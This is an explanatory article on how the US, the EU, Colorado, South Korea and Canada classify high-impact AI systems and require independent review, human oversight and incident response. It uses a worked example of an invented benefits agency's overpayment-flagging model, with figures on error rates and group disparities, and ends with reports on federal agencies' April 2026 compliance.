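# High-impact AI systems: independent review, human oversight and incident response

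## Which AI systems count as high-impact?

An AI system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, health, safety, work or access to services. Examples include tools that employers use to rank job applicants, that health insurers use to help decide whether to pay for a treatment, and that benefits agencies use to flag claims that may contain an overpayment. Organisations that run these systems rely on independent review, in which someone who did not build the system examines it, and on human oversight, which means that people can understand, check, correct or stop it. They also rely on incident response, which is what they do once they suspect that the system has caused harm. Whether the law requires any of these safeguards depends on how it classifies the system, and the tests vary by jurisdiction.

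### The US federal test

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) is a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget to US federal agencies, cited as M-25-21. It defines an AI system as high-impact when the system's output serves as a "principal basis" for a decision or action with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on certain interests. These include civil rights and privacy, health and safety, critical infrastructure, strategic government assets, and access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment or critical government services.

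The memorandum adds 15 categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. They include the allocation of care in public health insurance, risk assessments of foreign nationals who seek to enter the country, the identification of criminal suspects, and the detection of fraud in government services. They also include the screening of job applicants, but only for federal jobs, because the memorandum covers only agencies' own use of AI. An official who thinks a system in one of these categories does not meet the definition must submit that conclusion in writing to the agency's Chief AI Officer, the executive responsible for its AI policy. The agency must also publish a summary of the decision and its reasons. Some agencies have since used this process to remove systems from the high-impact category.

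The Office of Management and Budget states that a system can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so adding a person to the process does not by itself exempt it. The person's role can still affect whether the system's output is a "principal" basis for a decision. Suppose a benefits agency uses a model to flag claims for suspected overpayment. If staff suspend payments because of a flag, the flag is plainly a principal basis for the suspension. If a caseworker instead recalculates the entitlement for each flagged claim from wage and household records before writing to anyone, the agency could argue that the records are the principal basis and the flag only prompted the review. However, only flagged claimants face this check, and fraud detection is on the list of uses presumed to be high-impact. The agency would have to make its argument in writing, and the Chief AI Officer could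 reverse the conclusion at any time.

The memorandum's definition of AI has no minimum level of complexity, so it covers a small statistical model trained on past overpayments. It excludes software that only follows rules written by people. A fixed check that flags every claimant whose reported income differs from the tax record is therefore not covered, although it can do the same damage as the model.

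The duties apply to all executive agencies, including independent regulators, but not to national security systems or the intelligence community. Small, short pilots are exempt under certain conditions, and a Chief AI Officer can waive individual requirements. Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they had put the required practices in place. Agencies must stop using high-impact systems that do not comply. The memorandum creates no rights for the public.

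### Europe, Colorado and South Korea

| Rules | What brings a system in | Who must comply | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects | Federal executive agencies | 3 April 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Intended use is on a list, or the AI has a safety role in a regulated product | Chiefly providers and deployers | 2 December 2027 (listed uses); 2 August 2028 (regulated products) |
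| Colorado SB 26-189 | Output materially influences a consequential decision | Developers and deployers doing business in Colorado | 1 January 2027, with enforcement on hold |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Use in a listed field, with significant effects on life, safety or basic rights | Companies that develop AI or offer products and services built on it | 22 January 2026 |

The EU AI Act uses the category "high-risk AI system", and classification starts from the purpose intended by the provider, the Act's term for a developer. The Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, describes two routes into the category in *High-risk AI systems*. The first covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices and toys, where that law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. The second covers the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act,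 in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

Annex III lists systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Lawmakers included these systems because people who apply for or receive benefits usually depend on them and are in a vulnerable position towards the authority, according to *Recital 58* (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Under European Commission guidance, a tool that only recommends which official should assess an application is not covered, because it does not evaluate the claimant.

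A provider can also argue that a listed system is not high-risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. But according to *High risk AI systems*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, a listed system that profiles individuals is always high-risk. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone. A model that scores claimants for likely overpayment does this, so the invented agency could not make this argument. Providers that do make it must still register the system in an EU database. The law firm Cooley reports that the European Commission proposed in 2025 to drop this duty and that the Parliament and the member states refused.

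The European Union's high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems on the Annex III list and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to Cooley, the main reason was that the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were not ready. The delay covers the classification rules, the technical requirements and the duties of providers and deployers, which Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* identifies as Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Some other duties, including telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, kept their original date.

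A system already on the market before the new dates stays outside the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly. If a public authority uses it, however, it must comply by 2 August 2030 even if its design hasn't changed, as the compliance-software vendor Modulos explains. The 2030 date doesn't cover new systems, such as a benefits model that an agency puts into service in 2028, though some summaries, including Cooley's, give it for public authorities in general. The rules also apply to companies outside the EU if people use the system's output in the EU, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

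Colorado's threshold is lower than the federal one. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to technology that processes personal data and "materially influences" a consequential decision about someone's education, job, home, finances, insurance, health care or essential government services. An output materially influences a decision if it is more than a minimal factor and also affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. It need not be a principal basis for the decision. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) explains that employers who screen résumés are therefore not exempt just because a human reviews every output. California's rules, which also start on 1 January 2027, do not cover a tool if a person who understands the output analyses it and has the authority to decide otherwise, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A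 view from DC* (2026).

Under an October 2026 draft of Colorado's implementing rules, a score or ranking is presumed to have materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker reviewed it and the decision matches it. National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) gives the example of a promotion tool that scores candidates, where this holds even if the manager also interviews everyone and reads their files. An employer could rebut the presumption by showing, among other things, that the decision-maker independently analysed substantial primary evidence.

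The exclusions, however, are broad. Fraud-prevention activities do not count as consequential decisions. Hospitals, health plans and others subject to the federal health-privacy law HIPAA are largely exempt outside employment, and insurers already subject to Colorado's rules on insurance algorithms count as compliant in their insurance business. Public benefits are on the list of covered decisions, but the state's Department of Law takes the view that the law does not apply to state and local governments, according to Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026). The invented benefits agency would therefore fall outside the law on two grounds. The law also requires less of covered companies than the 2024 act it replaced. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the legislature dropped that act's risk-management and impact-assessment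 duties and instead required notices, correction of data and human review on request.

The Colorado law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the Department of Law adopted the rules on 19 November 2026, as National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and a federal court order currently prevents that. The AI company xAI has sued, and Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that enforcement must wait until 14 days after the court rules on any motion xAI files to block the law. xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to file that motion, but may decide not to.

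South Korea's AI Basic Act uses the same term as the US memorandum, high-impact AI, but its method is closer to the EU's. It lists fields such as energy, health care, hiring, loan screening and eligibility for public services, and covers systems in those fields that may significantly affect human life, physical safety or basic rights. The duties fall on "AI business operators", which include companies that develop AI and companies that build products or services on it. Each operator must check in advance whether its system is high-impact and can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm.

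### Who does what, and when

The laws divide responsibility mainly between the developer, which builds or sells the system, and the deployer, which uses it to make decisions about people. One organisation can be both, as when an agency trains its own model. A deployer that outsources work usually keeps its duties. Under Colorado's draft rules, for example, an employer that hires from a staffing firm's AI-generated shortlist is still the deployer.

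The operator is the person at the deployer who reads the output and acts on it, here the caseworker. In the EU Act, however, "operator" covers providers, deployers, importers and distributors, and in the Korean act it means a company. The reviewer examines the system or its impact assessment, a written analysis of the system's purpose, data, performance and possible harms. The affected person is the person the system helps to make a decision about, here the claimant.

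The safeguards apply at different times. Under M-25-21, the benefits agency would test the model and write an impact assessment before launch. A reviewer who took no part in development would comment on the assessment, and a named official would then sign to accept the risk. Once the model is running, human oversight applies to individual cases, after the model flags a case and before the agency sends a letter demanding repayment. After the letter, the claimant can ask for human review and appeal. The agency monitors the model throughout and begins incident response if it finds a problem. The Office of Management and Budget requires agencies to have a plan for taking a high-impact system out of use when it performs badly.

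Independent review and human oversight catch different errors. A reviewer with test results can discover that the model wrongly flags one in twenty correct claims, but cannot tell which claimants will be affected. A caseworker looking at one file may see that its flag is wrong but never learn that hundreds of others were wrong for the same reason.

### The benefits agency in numbers

Suppose the invented agency screens 100,000 claims a year and 2,000 of them contain an overpayment, a base rate of 2%. The model flags 80% of the overpaid claims and 5% of the 98,000 claims without an overpayment.

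| | Overpaid | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,600 | 4,900 | 6,500 |
| Not flagged | 400 | 93,100 | 93,500 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

The 4,900 are correct claims that the model wrongly flagged, or false positives, and the 400 are cases it missed. Only 1,600 of the 6,500 flags, or about 25%, are right, even though the model wrongly flags just 5% of correct claims. Developers are more likely to advertise the 5% figure, but a claimant who has just received a letter has more use for the share of flags that are wrong, which is about three in four.

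Most flags are wrong because few claims are overpaid. Before screening, the odds that a claim is overpaid are 1 to 49. An overpaid claim is 16 times as likely to be flagged as a correct one (80% against 5%), so a flag raises the odds to 16 to 49. That is 16 chances in 65, the same 25%. If 10% of claims were overpaid, the same model would produce 8,000 right flags and 4,500 wrong ones, so 64% of its flags would be right. A developer who tested the model on a group with many overpayments could therefore report a much higher share of right flags than the agency would get.

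Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. The model classifies 94.7% of the 100,000 claims correctly, but a model that flagged nothing would be 98% accurate. The flags are still useful because they lead staff to 1,600 overpayments among 6,500 claims, whereas picking 6,500 claims at random would find about 130.

Models of this kind usually produce a score, and the agency chooses the cut-off above which a claim is flagged. Raising the cut-off spares some of the 4,900 claimants but misses more overpayments, and lowering it does the opposite. Missed overpayments are also harder to find than wrong flags. A wrong flag can come to light when a caseworker checks it or a claimant complains, but nobody complains about a missed overpayment, and the 400 are among 93,500 claims that no one has a reason to open. To estimate their number, the agency has to check a random sample of unflagged claims, and a sample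 of 1,000 would include about four.

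## What does an independent review examine?

Before a high-impact AI system launches, its independent reviewer works mainly from other people's documents, especially the impact assessment. The Office of Management and Budget requires US federal agencies to cover seven things in that assessment: the system's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of the data, the potential impacts, a schedule for reassessment, the costs, the independent reviewer's comments, and the signature of the official who accepts the risk. Agencies must also test the system before launch, and the reviewer needs the test results to judge most of the assessment.

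### Purpose, benefit and cost

The agency has to state the system's purpose and support the expected benefit over its existing process with metrics or qualitative analysis. For the hypothetical benefits agency, "reducing fraud" would be the wrong purpose. A model trained to find overpayments cannot show intent to deceive, because an overpayment can result from a mistake by the claimant or the agency.

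The comparison needs a realistic baseline. The model finds far more overpayments than random selection would, but few agencies pick claims at random. Suppose caseworkers already check 6,500 claims a year, chosen from tip-offs and mismatched tax records, and find 1,200 overpayments. The model finds 1,600, so its benefit is 400 extra overpayments.

The cost analysis covers direct costs and expected savings, but it can easily leave out staff time. If a proper check takes two hours, checking 6,500 flags a year takes 13,000 hours, and caseworkers spend 9,800 of those hours on claims that were in order.

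### Fitness of the data

The agency must summarise the data used to design, train, test and operate the system, explain how it collected and prepared the data, and say why they suit the purpose. If the data include information about legally protected classes, such as race or sex, the summary must describe that information.

Records of past overpayments are unreliable training data because an agency knows only about the overpayments it looked for. If staff used to check one district more often than others, the records will show more overpayments there, and a model trained on them will flag that district more. The records may also include debts that the agency later cancelled on appeal. A reviewer can test for these problems by drawing a few hundred past cases at random and comparing each recorded result with the case file.

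The data the model receives in use can also differ from its training data. A developer may have trained it on complete year-end wage records, while the live system runs on provisional monthly figures. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* tells reviewers to check the controls on the data a system generates as well as the data it uses. In the benefits agency, this year's flags determine which claims staff check, and those checks become next year's training data.

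### Accuracy under real conditions

Pre-deployment tests must reflect the outcomes that the agency expects in real use. The benefits agency could draw 1,000 recent claims at random, have caseworkers recalculate each one from the records without seeing the model's output, and compare their results with the model's. If caseworkers could see the model's flags, the flags might influence them, and the test would partly compare the model with itself.

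A random sample includes overpayments at about the rate they occur in practice, so it measures the wrong-flag rate more precisely than the detection rate. About 980 of the 1,000 claims would be correct, enough to estimate a wrong-flag rate of 5% to within about 1.4 percentage points. Only about 20 would be overpaid, so if the model caught 16 of them, its true detection rate could be anywhere from roughly 60% to 90%. To narrow that range, the agency has to test the model on additional known overpayments and report those results separately from the random sample's.

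The agency should decide what counts as a pass before it sees the results. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, expects organisations to document the sampling method and size, the target accuracy rate and the acceptable tolerance (*Human review*). The Office of Management and Budget advises agencies to make sure that vendors have not trained their systems on the test data. A model trained on the test claims can score well on them and do much worse on new ones.

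### Purchased systems with closed code

The Office of Management and Budget requires an agency to test a high-impact AI system even if the vendor refuses to show its code, model or training data. The agency can, for example, query the system and observe the outputs, or give the vendor evaluation data and obtain the results.

The reviewer can query the system without seeing its code. They submit the 1,000 claims whose correct answers caseworkers have established and count the errors. They can then change one detail of a claim at a time, such as the postcode, or whether the same yearly income comes from one employer or three. If the score jumps, the model responds to that detail. Submitting the same claim twice shows whether the answer is stable. This method can miss faults that appear only in rare combinations of circumstances, and it does not explain why the model behaves as it does.

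In the other method, the agency sends the vendor the claims but keeps the answers. The vendor returns a flag or score for each claim, and the agency calculates the error rates itself. The agency has to trust that the vendor ran the version it is selling, so it is sensible to hold back part of the sample and run it through the live system after delivery. Real claims also contain personal data. The Office of Management and Budget says contracts should stop vendors from using federal data to improve their commercial products without the agency's express permission.

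Both methods depend on rights that are easiest to obtain before the contract is signed. According to Federal Budget IQ, the federal procurement memorandum directs agencies to use contracts that require vendors to provide the access and time needed for independent evaluation and to disclose their own test methods and results. The Federation of American Scientists found, however, that agencies and vendors struggled to decide when in a purchase to carry out the risk and impact assessments. In Canada, the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* reserved the government's right to access and test proprietary systems when necessary for an audit, investigation or court case, and to let outside parties do so.

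A vendor's own study is useful evidence, but the customer should not rely on it alone. In 2023, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against workplace discrimination, issued guidance that held employers responsible for the effects of purchased hiring tools, whatever the vendor had predicted (Mondaq, *EEOC Releases New AI Guidance For Employers*, 2023).

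### Differences between groups

The potential impacts part of the assessment covers privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, and planned measures against harms such as unlawful discrimination. It must consider the effects of both using and not using the AI. To judge the risk of discrimination, a reviewer needs error rates for each group, because an average can hide large differences.

Suppose 20,000 of the benefits agency's 100,000 claimants belong to a minority group. Among both this group and the other claimants, 2% of claims contain an overpayment, and the model catches 80% of these overpayments.

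| | Minority group | Everyone else | All claimants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 20,000 | 80,000 | 100,000 |
| Correct claims | 19,600 | 78,400 | 98,000 |
| Correct claims wrongly flagged | 2,156 | 2,744 | 4,900 |
| Wrong-flag rate | 11% | 3.5% | 5% |
| Overpaid claims flagged | 320 | 1,280 | 1,600 |
| Share of flags that are right | 13% | 32% | 25% |

The 5% average is accurate, but among people whose claims are correct, members of the minority group are about three times as likely to be flagged as others. The group makes up 20% of claimants but receives 44% of the wrong flags. The model is no better at finding overpayments in this group, so the extra wrong flags bring no benefit.

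The model can produce this gap without any information about group membership, for example if it treats irregular income as a warning sign and members of the group more often have several part-time jobs. Changing one detail at a time, as described above, can help find the cause.

The random sample of 1,000 claims would be large enough to reveal the difference. It would contain about 196 correct claims from the minority group, of which the model would wrongly flag about 22. It would also contain about 784 correct claims from everyone else, of which the model would wrongly flag about 27. The sample would be too small to assess small subgroups, such as older women within the minority group, or to compare how well the model detects overpayments, because only about four overpaid claims would come from the minority group.

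The agency also has to know which group each person belongs to, and it may not hold that information or be allowed to use it. In the EU, data on ethnicity and health have special protection. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus extended the legal basis for processing data for certain kinds of bias detection.

### The four-fifths rule

US employers have long used a test for group differences in hiring. It compares selection rates, the share of each group's applicants who are selected, and treats two rates as substantially different if the lower is less than 80% of the higher. If a screening tool puts forward 50 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the ratio is 60% and the tool fails. If it puts forward 45 of every 100 women instead, the ratio is 90% and it passes.

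The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. According to Mondaq's *EEOC Takes On Title VII And AI*, the EEOC warned in 2023 that a tool that passes might still be unlawful, and that courts often use statistical significance instead. In a group of ten applicants, one more rejection can turn a pass into a fail.

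The federal government is withdrawing the guidelines. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that they rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. Two other federal bodies have since removed their versions. National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026) reports that on 16 October the EEOC sent a final rule rescinding its own version to the White House for review, projected to take effect in January 2027. That version, which matters most to private employers, was still in force at that point. Title VII itself has not changed, so applicants can still sue over a tool's unequal effects. Experts quoted in Maurer's *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’* (2026) said employers should not take the change as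 permission to stop analysing those effects.

The rule works poorly for the benefits agency, where being selected is bad for the claimant. If the reviewer counts claimants the model leaves alone, the rates are 87.6% for the minority group and 95% for everyone else. The ratio is 92%, which passes easily. If the reviewer counts flags instead, the rates are 12.4% and 5%, so the minority group is flagged about two and a half times as often. Both calculations use the same 6,500 flags. When only a small share of people receive the bad outcome, a large relative difference in that share between groups barely changes the ratio of good outcomes, so a reviewer should look at the wrong flags directly.

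### Why fairness measures conflict

A reviewer might want a model's wrong-flag rate to be the same in two groups and its flags to be equally reliable in both. If overpayments are more common in one group, a model that makes mistakes generally cannot meet both requirements.

Suppose, for this calculation only, that 1,000 of the 2,000 overpayments are in the minority group (5% of its claims) and 1,000 are among everyone else (1.25% of their claims). The model still catches 80% of the overpayments and flags 4,900 correct claims in total.

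| What the agency equalises | Group | Wrong-flag rate | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong-flag rate | Minority group | 5% | 46% |
| Wrong-flag rate | Everyone else | 5% | 17% |
| Reliability of a flag | Minority group | 12.9% | 25% |
| Reliability of a flag | Everyone else | 3.1% | 25% |

With equal error rates, a flag multiplies the odds of an overpayment by 16 in both groups. The odds start at 1 to 19 in the minority group and 1 to 79 in the other group, so a flag raises them to 16 to 19 and 16 to 79. To make the final odds equal, the agency has to flag far more correct claims in the minority group. Error rates and final odds can both be equal only if overpayments are equally common in both groups or the model never flags a correct claim.

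Which measure matters more depends on what a flag does. If a flag stops someone's payments, the wrong-flag rate matters more because it is the risk that someone with a correct claim will be flagged. If a flag only sends a file to a caseworker who will recalculate it, unequal reliability mostly wastes staff time, although people in the group with less reliable flags still face more needless checks.

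This does not justify the gap in the main example, where overpayments are equally common in both groups, so the agency could have equal wrong-flag rates and equally reliable flags at once. Separate cut-offs for each group could narrow the gap, but they would treat people differently because of their group. In US employment law, treating a person less favourably because of a protected characteristic is intentional discrimination. Correcting the input that causes the wrong flags, then testing again, is usually better.

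### Staff, appeals and shutdown

The Office of Management and Budget requires regular training for operators on the particular system they use, human oversight suited to the use, and, where practicable, a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm. Before launch, a reviewer can calculate whether the planned staffing allows enough time for oversight. If the benefits agency assigns three caseworkers, each working about 1,600 hours a year, they will have 44 minutes for each flag, but a proper check takes two hours, so the agency would need eight caseworkers. The ICO also expects organisations to give human reviewers a manageable caseload and to log each override of the system and the reason for it.

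People affected by an AI-enabled decision must have access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". An agency can adapt an appeals process it already has. For the benefits agency, the reviewer should check that the draft letter to claimants names the records behind the alleged debt and gives the deadline and address for a challenge. The reviewer should also find out whether the agency will start deducting money before it decides the appeal.

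The plan for shutting the system down needs to specify in similar detail who can order a shutdown, how staff will choose claims the next morning, and what happens to flags already in the queue. The ICO suggests falling back to manual processing for an agreed period while developers fix the fault. An agency can't do this if it has already dismissed the staff who used to select claims by hand.

The impact assessment must also contain a schedule for periodic reassessment and rules for reassessing the system after a significant modification. Before launch, the reviewer can only check that the schedule has dates and that someone is responsible for it.

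### The findings and the signature

The reviewer must identify potential concerns or gaps in the impact assessment. The agency must put any comments in the file and give them to the person who will accept the risk. The memorandum requires the reviewer to come from within the agency and to have taken no part in development. Whether this standard is adequate is open to dispute. The memorandum gives the reviewer no veto and does not require the agency to answer the comments in writing.

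The official who accepts the risk of an AI system may be close to the project. The Office of Management and Budget wants officials at "the lowest appropriate level" to accept risk, and encourages agencies to choose someone accountable for the outcome of the programme that uses the AI. That person will usually know the work well, but will also have a reason to want the system running.

The public sees little of these reviews. The Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) has agencies answer questions about each deployed high-impact system in a public inventory. Most of the risk management questions are multiple choice, including the one on whether an independent review took place. Agencies describe each system's potential impacts in their own words, but the form has no field for the reviewer's findings.

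In practice a reviewer can recommend approval, approval with conditions, or refusal. For the benefits agency, the choice depends as much on what follows a flag as on the model:

- **Approve.** The model finds more overpayments than the current process, wrong-flag rates are similar across groups, and the agency has enough caseworkers. The main example fails on the second point.
- **Approve with conditions.** A caseworker recalculates every flagged claim before any letter goes out or payment stops, the agency assigns eight caseworkers instead of three, and it looks for the cause of the 11% rate. A new test on a fixed date has to show a smaller gap, or the agency switches the model off.
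- **Refuse.** A flag suspends payments automatically, so 2,156 people in the minority group would lose money each year although their claims were correct. Refusal is also right if the vendor blocks testing or if nobody can establish which past claims were really overpaid.

Conditions need a date, a number and a named person, because a condition like "monitor for bias" is too vague to enforce. If the agency cannot adequately reduce the risks, the Office of Management and Budget requires it to stop using the AI.

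### Self-assessment in the European Union

The EU AI Act divides responsibilities between the provider and the deployer. The provider must complete a conformity assessment before it sells the system or puts it into use. The assessment must show that the system meets requirements on risk management, data, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Risk management means identifying and reducing the risks the system poses to people's health, safety or rights.

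For most listed uses, the provider carries out that check itself. The European Commission's *Article 43* summarises the rule as it stood before the Digital Omnibus amended it. Providers of biometric systems need an outside assessor, called a notified body, unless they fully apply the relevant standards or common specifications. Providers in the other seven areas, including benefits, use internal control. According to Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*, the provider verifies its own quality management system, examines its own technical documentation for compliance, and confirms that its development process and monitoring match that documentation. The Commission can later require outside assessment in these areas, taking into account how well internal control works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

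Article 27 requires certain deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. The requirement covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and some others, but systems used in critical infrastructure are exempt, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*. The deployer describes how it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, the specific risks to their rights, the human oversight, and what it will do if those risks materialise. It then notifies the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the rules, of the results. The deployer can list the risk of discrimination without measuring it. Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025) argue in *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* that AI can affect more rights than the 23 the Act identifies.

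If the benefits agency built its own model, it would be both provider and deployer and would write both assessments. No outsider would have to test before launch whether the 5% average included an 11% rate.

### Scaled review in Canada

Canada decides how much review a federal system needs by giving it a score. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. Departments complete it at the start of the design phase and again before launch, and publish the final result. The score, as a percentage of the maximum, places the system in one of four levels:

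| Level | Score | Peer review before launch |
|---|---|---|
| I, little to no impact | 0–25% | None |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert |
| III, high | 51–75% | At least one expert |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | At least two experts, who produce at least two independent reports |

A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points can deduct 15% from its risk score, which can lower the system's level. A system with 90 risk points scores 53% and falls in Level III, but the deduction reduces it to 76.5 points, or 45%, which is Level II. Under the 2023 text of the directive, which the government amended in June 2025, a human had to make the final decision at Level III but not at Level II. A high mitigation score could therefore remove the requirement for a human decision-maker.

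The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer, which lowers the score on the risk questions. Peer reviewers have to catch this. Their first task is to check the answers against the evidence and confirm the level. If they find discrepancies that call for a new assessment, they should pause the review until the department has dealt with them. But Level I systems have no peer review, so no peer reviewer checks whether a low score was right. In the Government of Canada's published *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning workload tool, for example, the department scored the tool at 30 points, which put it in Level I.

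Above that level, reviewers examine mostly the same things as in the American process, including data quality, privacy and fairness. The guide also tells them to check security safeguards and model development choices. They should have access to the model where possible, and the department gives them documents such as bias tests, audit trails and performance figures. They assess this evidence "without necessarily replicating the outputs", so a peer review can be completed without anyone outside the project rerunning a test. The guide suggests allowing one to three months.

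The report separates major issues, which often require substantial changes before launch, from minor ones. An 11% wrong-flag rate for one group would be a major issue. The department writes a response, and the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme considers both documents before launch. The department must then publish the review, or a plain-language summary if security, privacy or intellectual property prevents full disclosure. It does not have to publish its response.

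The Canadian rules also cover some systems that the American rules leave out. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes rule-based software that replaces or assists an official's judgment, as well as pilot projects whose outputs affect real clients. It lists estimating the probability of fraud in a transaction as a covered use, and a system stays in scope even if an officer makes the final decision. The largest gap is the Canada Revenue Agency, which collects the country's taxes and is exempt under its own founding law.

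## Who counts as an independent reviewer, and what have reviews found?

M-25-21 lets a US federal agency choose any of its own employees to review a high-impact system, as long as that person took no part in developing it. Other rules call for an outside reviewer, and some reviewers can start without anyone's permission. Whoever pays for a review and sets its scope can influence what the reviewer looks for.

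### Degrees of independence

| Reviewer | Who pays | Who chooses the scope | Who reads the result | Can the reviewer block use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague who did not work on the system | The agency | The agency, above a minimum in the memorandum | The official who accepts the risk | No |
| Auditor hired by the deployer | The deployer or the vendor | The client and auditor, above any legal minimum | The client, and sometimes the public in summary | No |
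| Body designated by the state, such as an EU notified body | The provider | The law | The provider and the authorities | Yes, by refusing a certificate |
| Public auditor or regulator | Taxpayers | The auditor or regulator, within its legal powers | The legislature and usually the public | Regulators often can, auditors usually cannot |
| Outside researchers | Universities, charities or grants | The researchers | Anyone, once they publish | No |

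The colleague usually has the best access. In the benefits agency, they could open claim files, question the developers and test the live system, but they may also have to work with the project team again next month. The 2024 memorandum that M-25-21 replaced gave the review to the agency's Chief AI Officer or an advisory board, according to *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026). That gave the reviewer more authority but not always more distance from the project. *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) found that 89% of the Chief AI Officers whom agencies had publicly named by October 2024 already held another senior post. For 29%, that post was Chief Information Officer, the executive in charge of the agency's computer systems.

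An auditor hired by the deployer sees what the deployer hands over, and a deployer that dislikes the result can hire a different auditor the next year. The provider also pays the notified body, but cannot sell the system without its certificate.

Public auditors can obtain records that nobody else outside the agency sees. The Small Business Administration, which backs loans to small firms, was slow to publish its legally required AI inventory. But it gave an internal list of 21 AI uses to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, according to the federal technology news site FedScoop. The GAO can only recommend changes, though agencies often accept them. The IRS, the federal tax agency, agreed to all eight recommendations in a GAO review of its AI, including better checks on its inventory.

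Researchers have access to what organisations publish, what they can collect themselves and what courts order agencies to disclose. For the benefits agency, these sources might not include the claim-level data needed to find the 11% wrong-flag rate in the minority group.

### The April 2026 federal deadline

FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* is the fullest account of how agencies handled the memorandum's 3 April 2026 deadline. Its reporters contacted 28 agencies.

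The Department of Veterans Affairs said it had complied. It filled in the nine compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, which include tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. It moved four other uses back to pre-deployment or retired them. The Department of Labor listed one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information, and said it had paused or discontinued anything that did not comply.

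NASA's inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review of the agency's single high-impact system and that staff were still developing the monitoring, although a spokesperson said the system had the proper guardrails. The Environmental Protection Agency's one deployed high-impact system also did not yet meet all the requirements. Two State Department systems had no information about an appeal process. None of these agencies reported switching off these systems, although the memorandum requires it.

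Other agencies reclassified systems as not high-impact, which removes the requirement for an independent review. The Department of Energy did this with its two deployed high-impact uses, both versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it with a records-management system. These decisions may well be right, since a general office assistant is rarely a principal basis for a decision about anyone, but no independent reviewer has to agree with them.

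According to its inventory entry, the Department of Energy's Chief AI Officer also waived the independent review itself for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons learned, and told the Office of Management and Budget. A waiver is lawful only if meeting the requirement would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or create an unacceptable impediment to critical operations. A colleague's review of a document search seems unlikely to do either. The department had also classified the tool as not high-impact, in which case it needed no waiver.

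The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security had posted no update when FedScoop published its article. Homeland Security had been through a partial government shutdown of more than 50 days, but agencies had known the deadline for a year.

Homeland Security, which has more than 50 high-impact uses, posted its update in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* compared it with the January version:

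- Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers, gave no reason, and deleted the risk-management answers it had already filled in.
- Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a licence-plate tracking tool back to "pilot", which exempts it from most safeguards, and erased its safeguard fields. The department says the tool became operational in September 2025.
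- ICE retired the "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated from one to five how likely noncitizens were to abscond while their cases were pending. It also retired an AI tool for screening résumés.
- The Transportation Security Administration raised a screening tool to high-impact and described its safeguards, but said an appeal process was not applicable.

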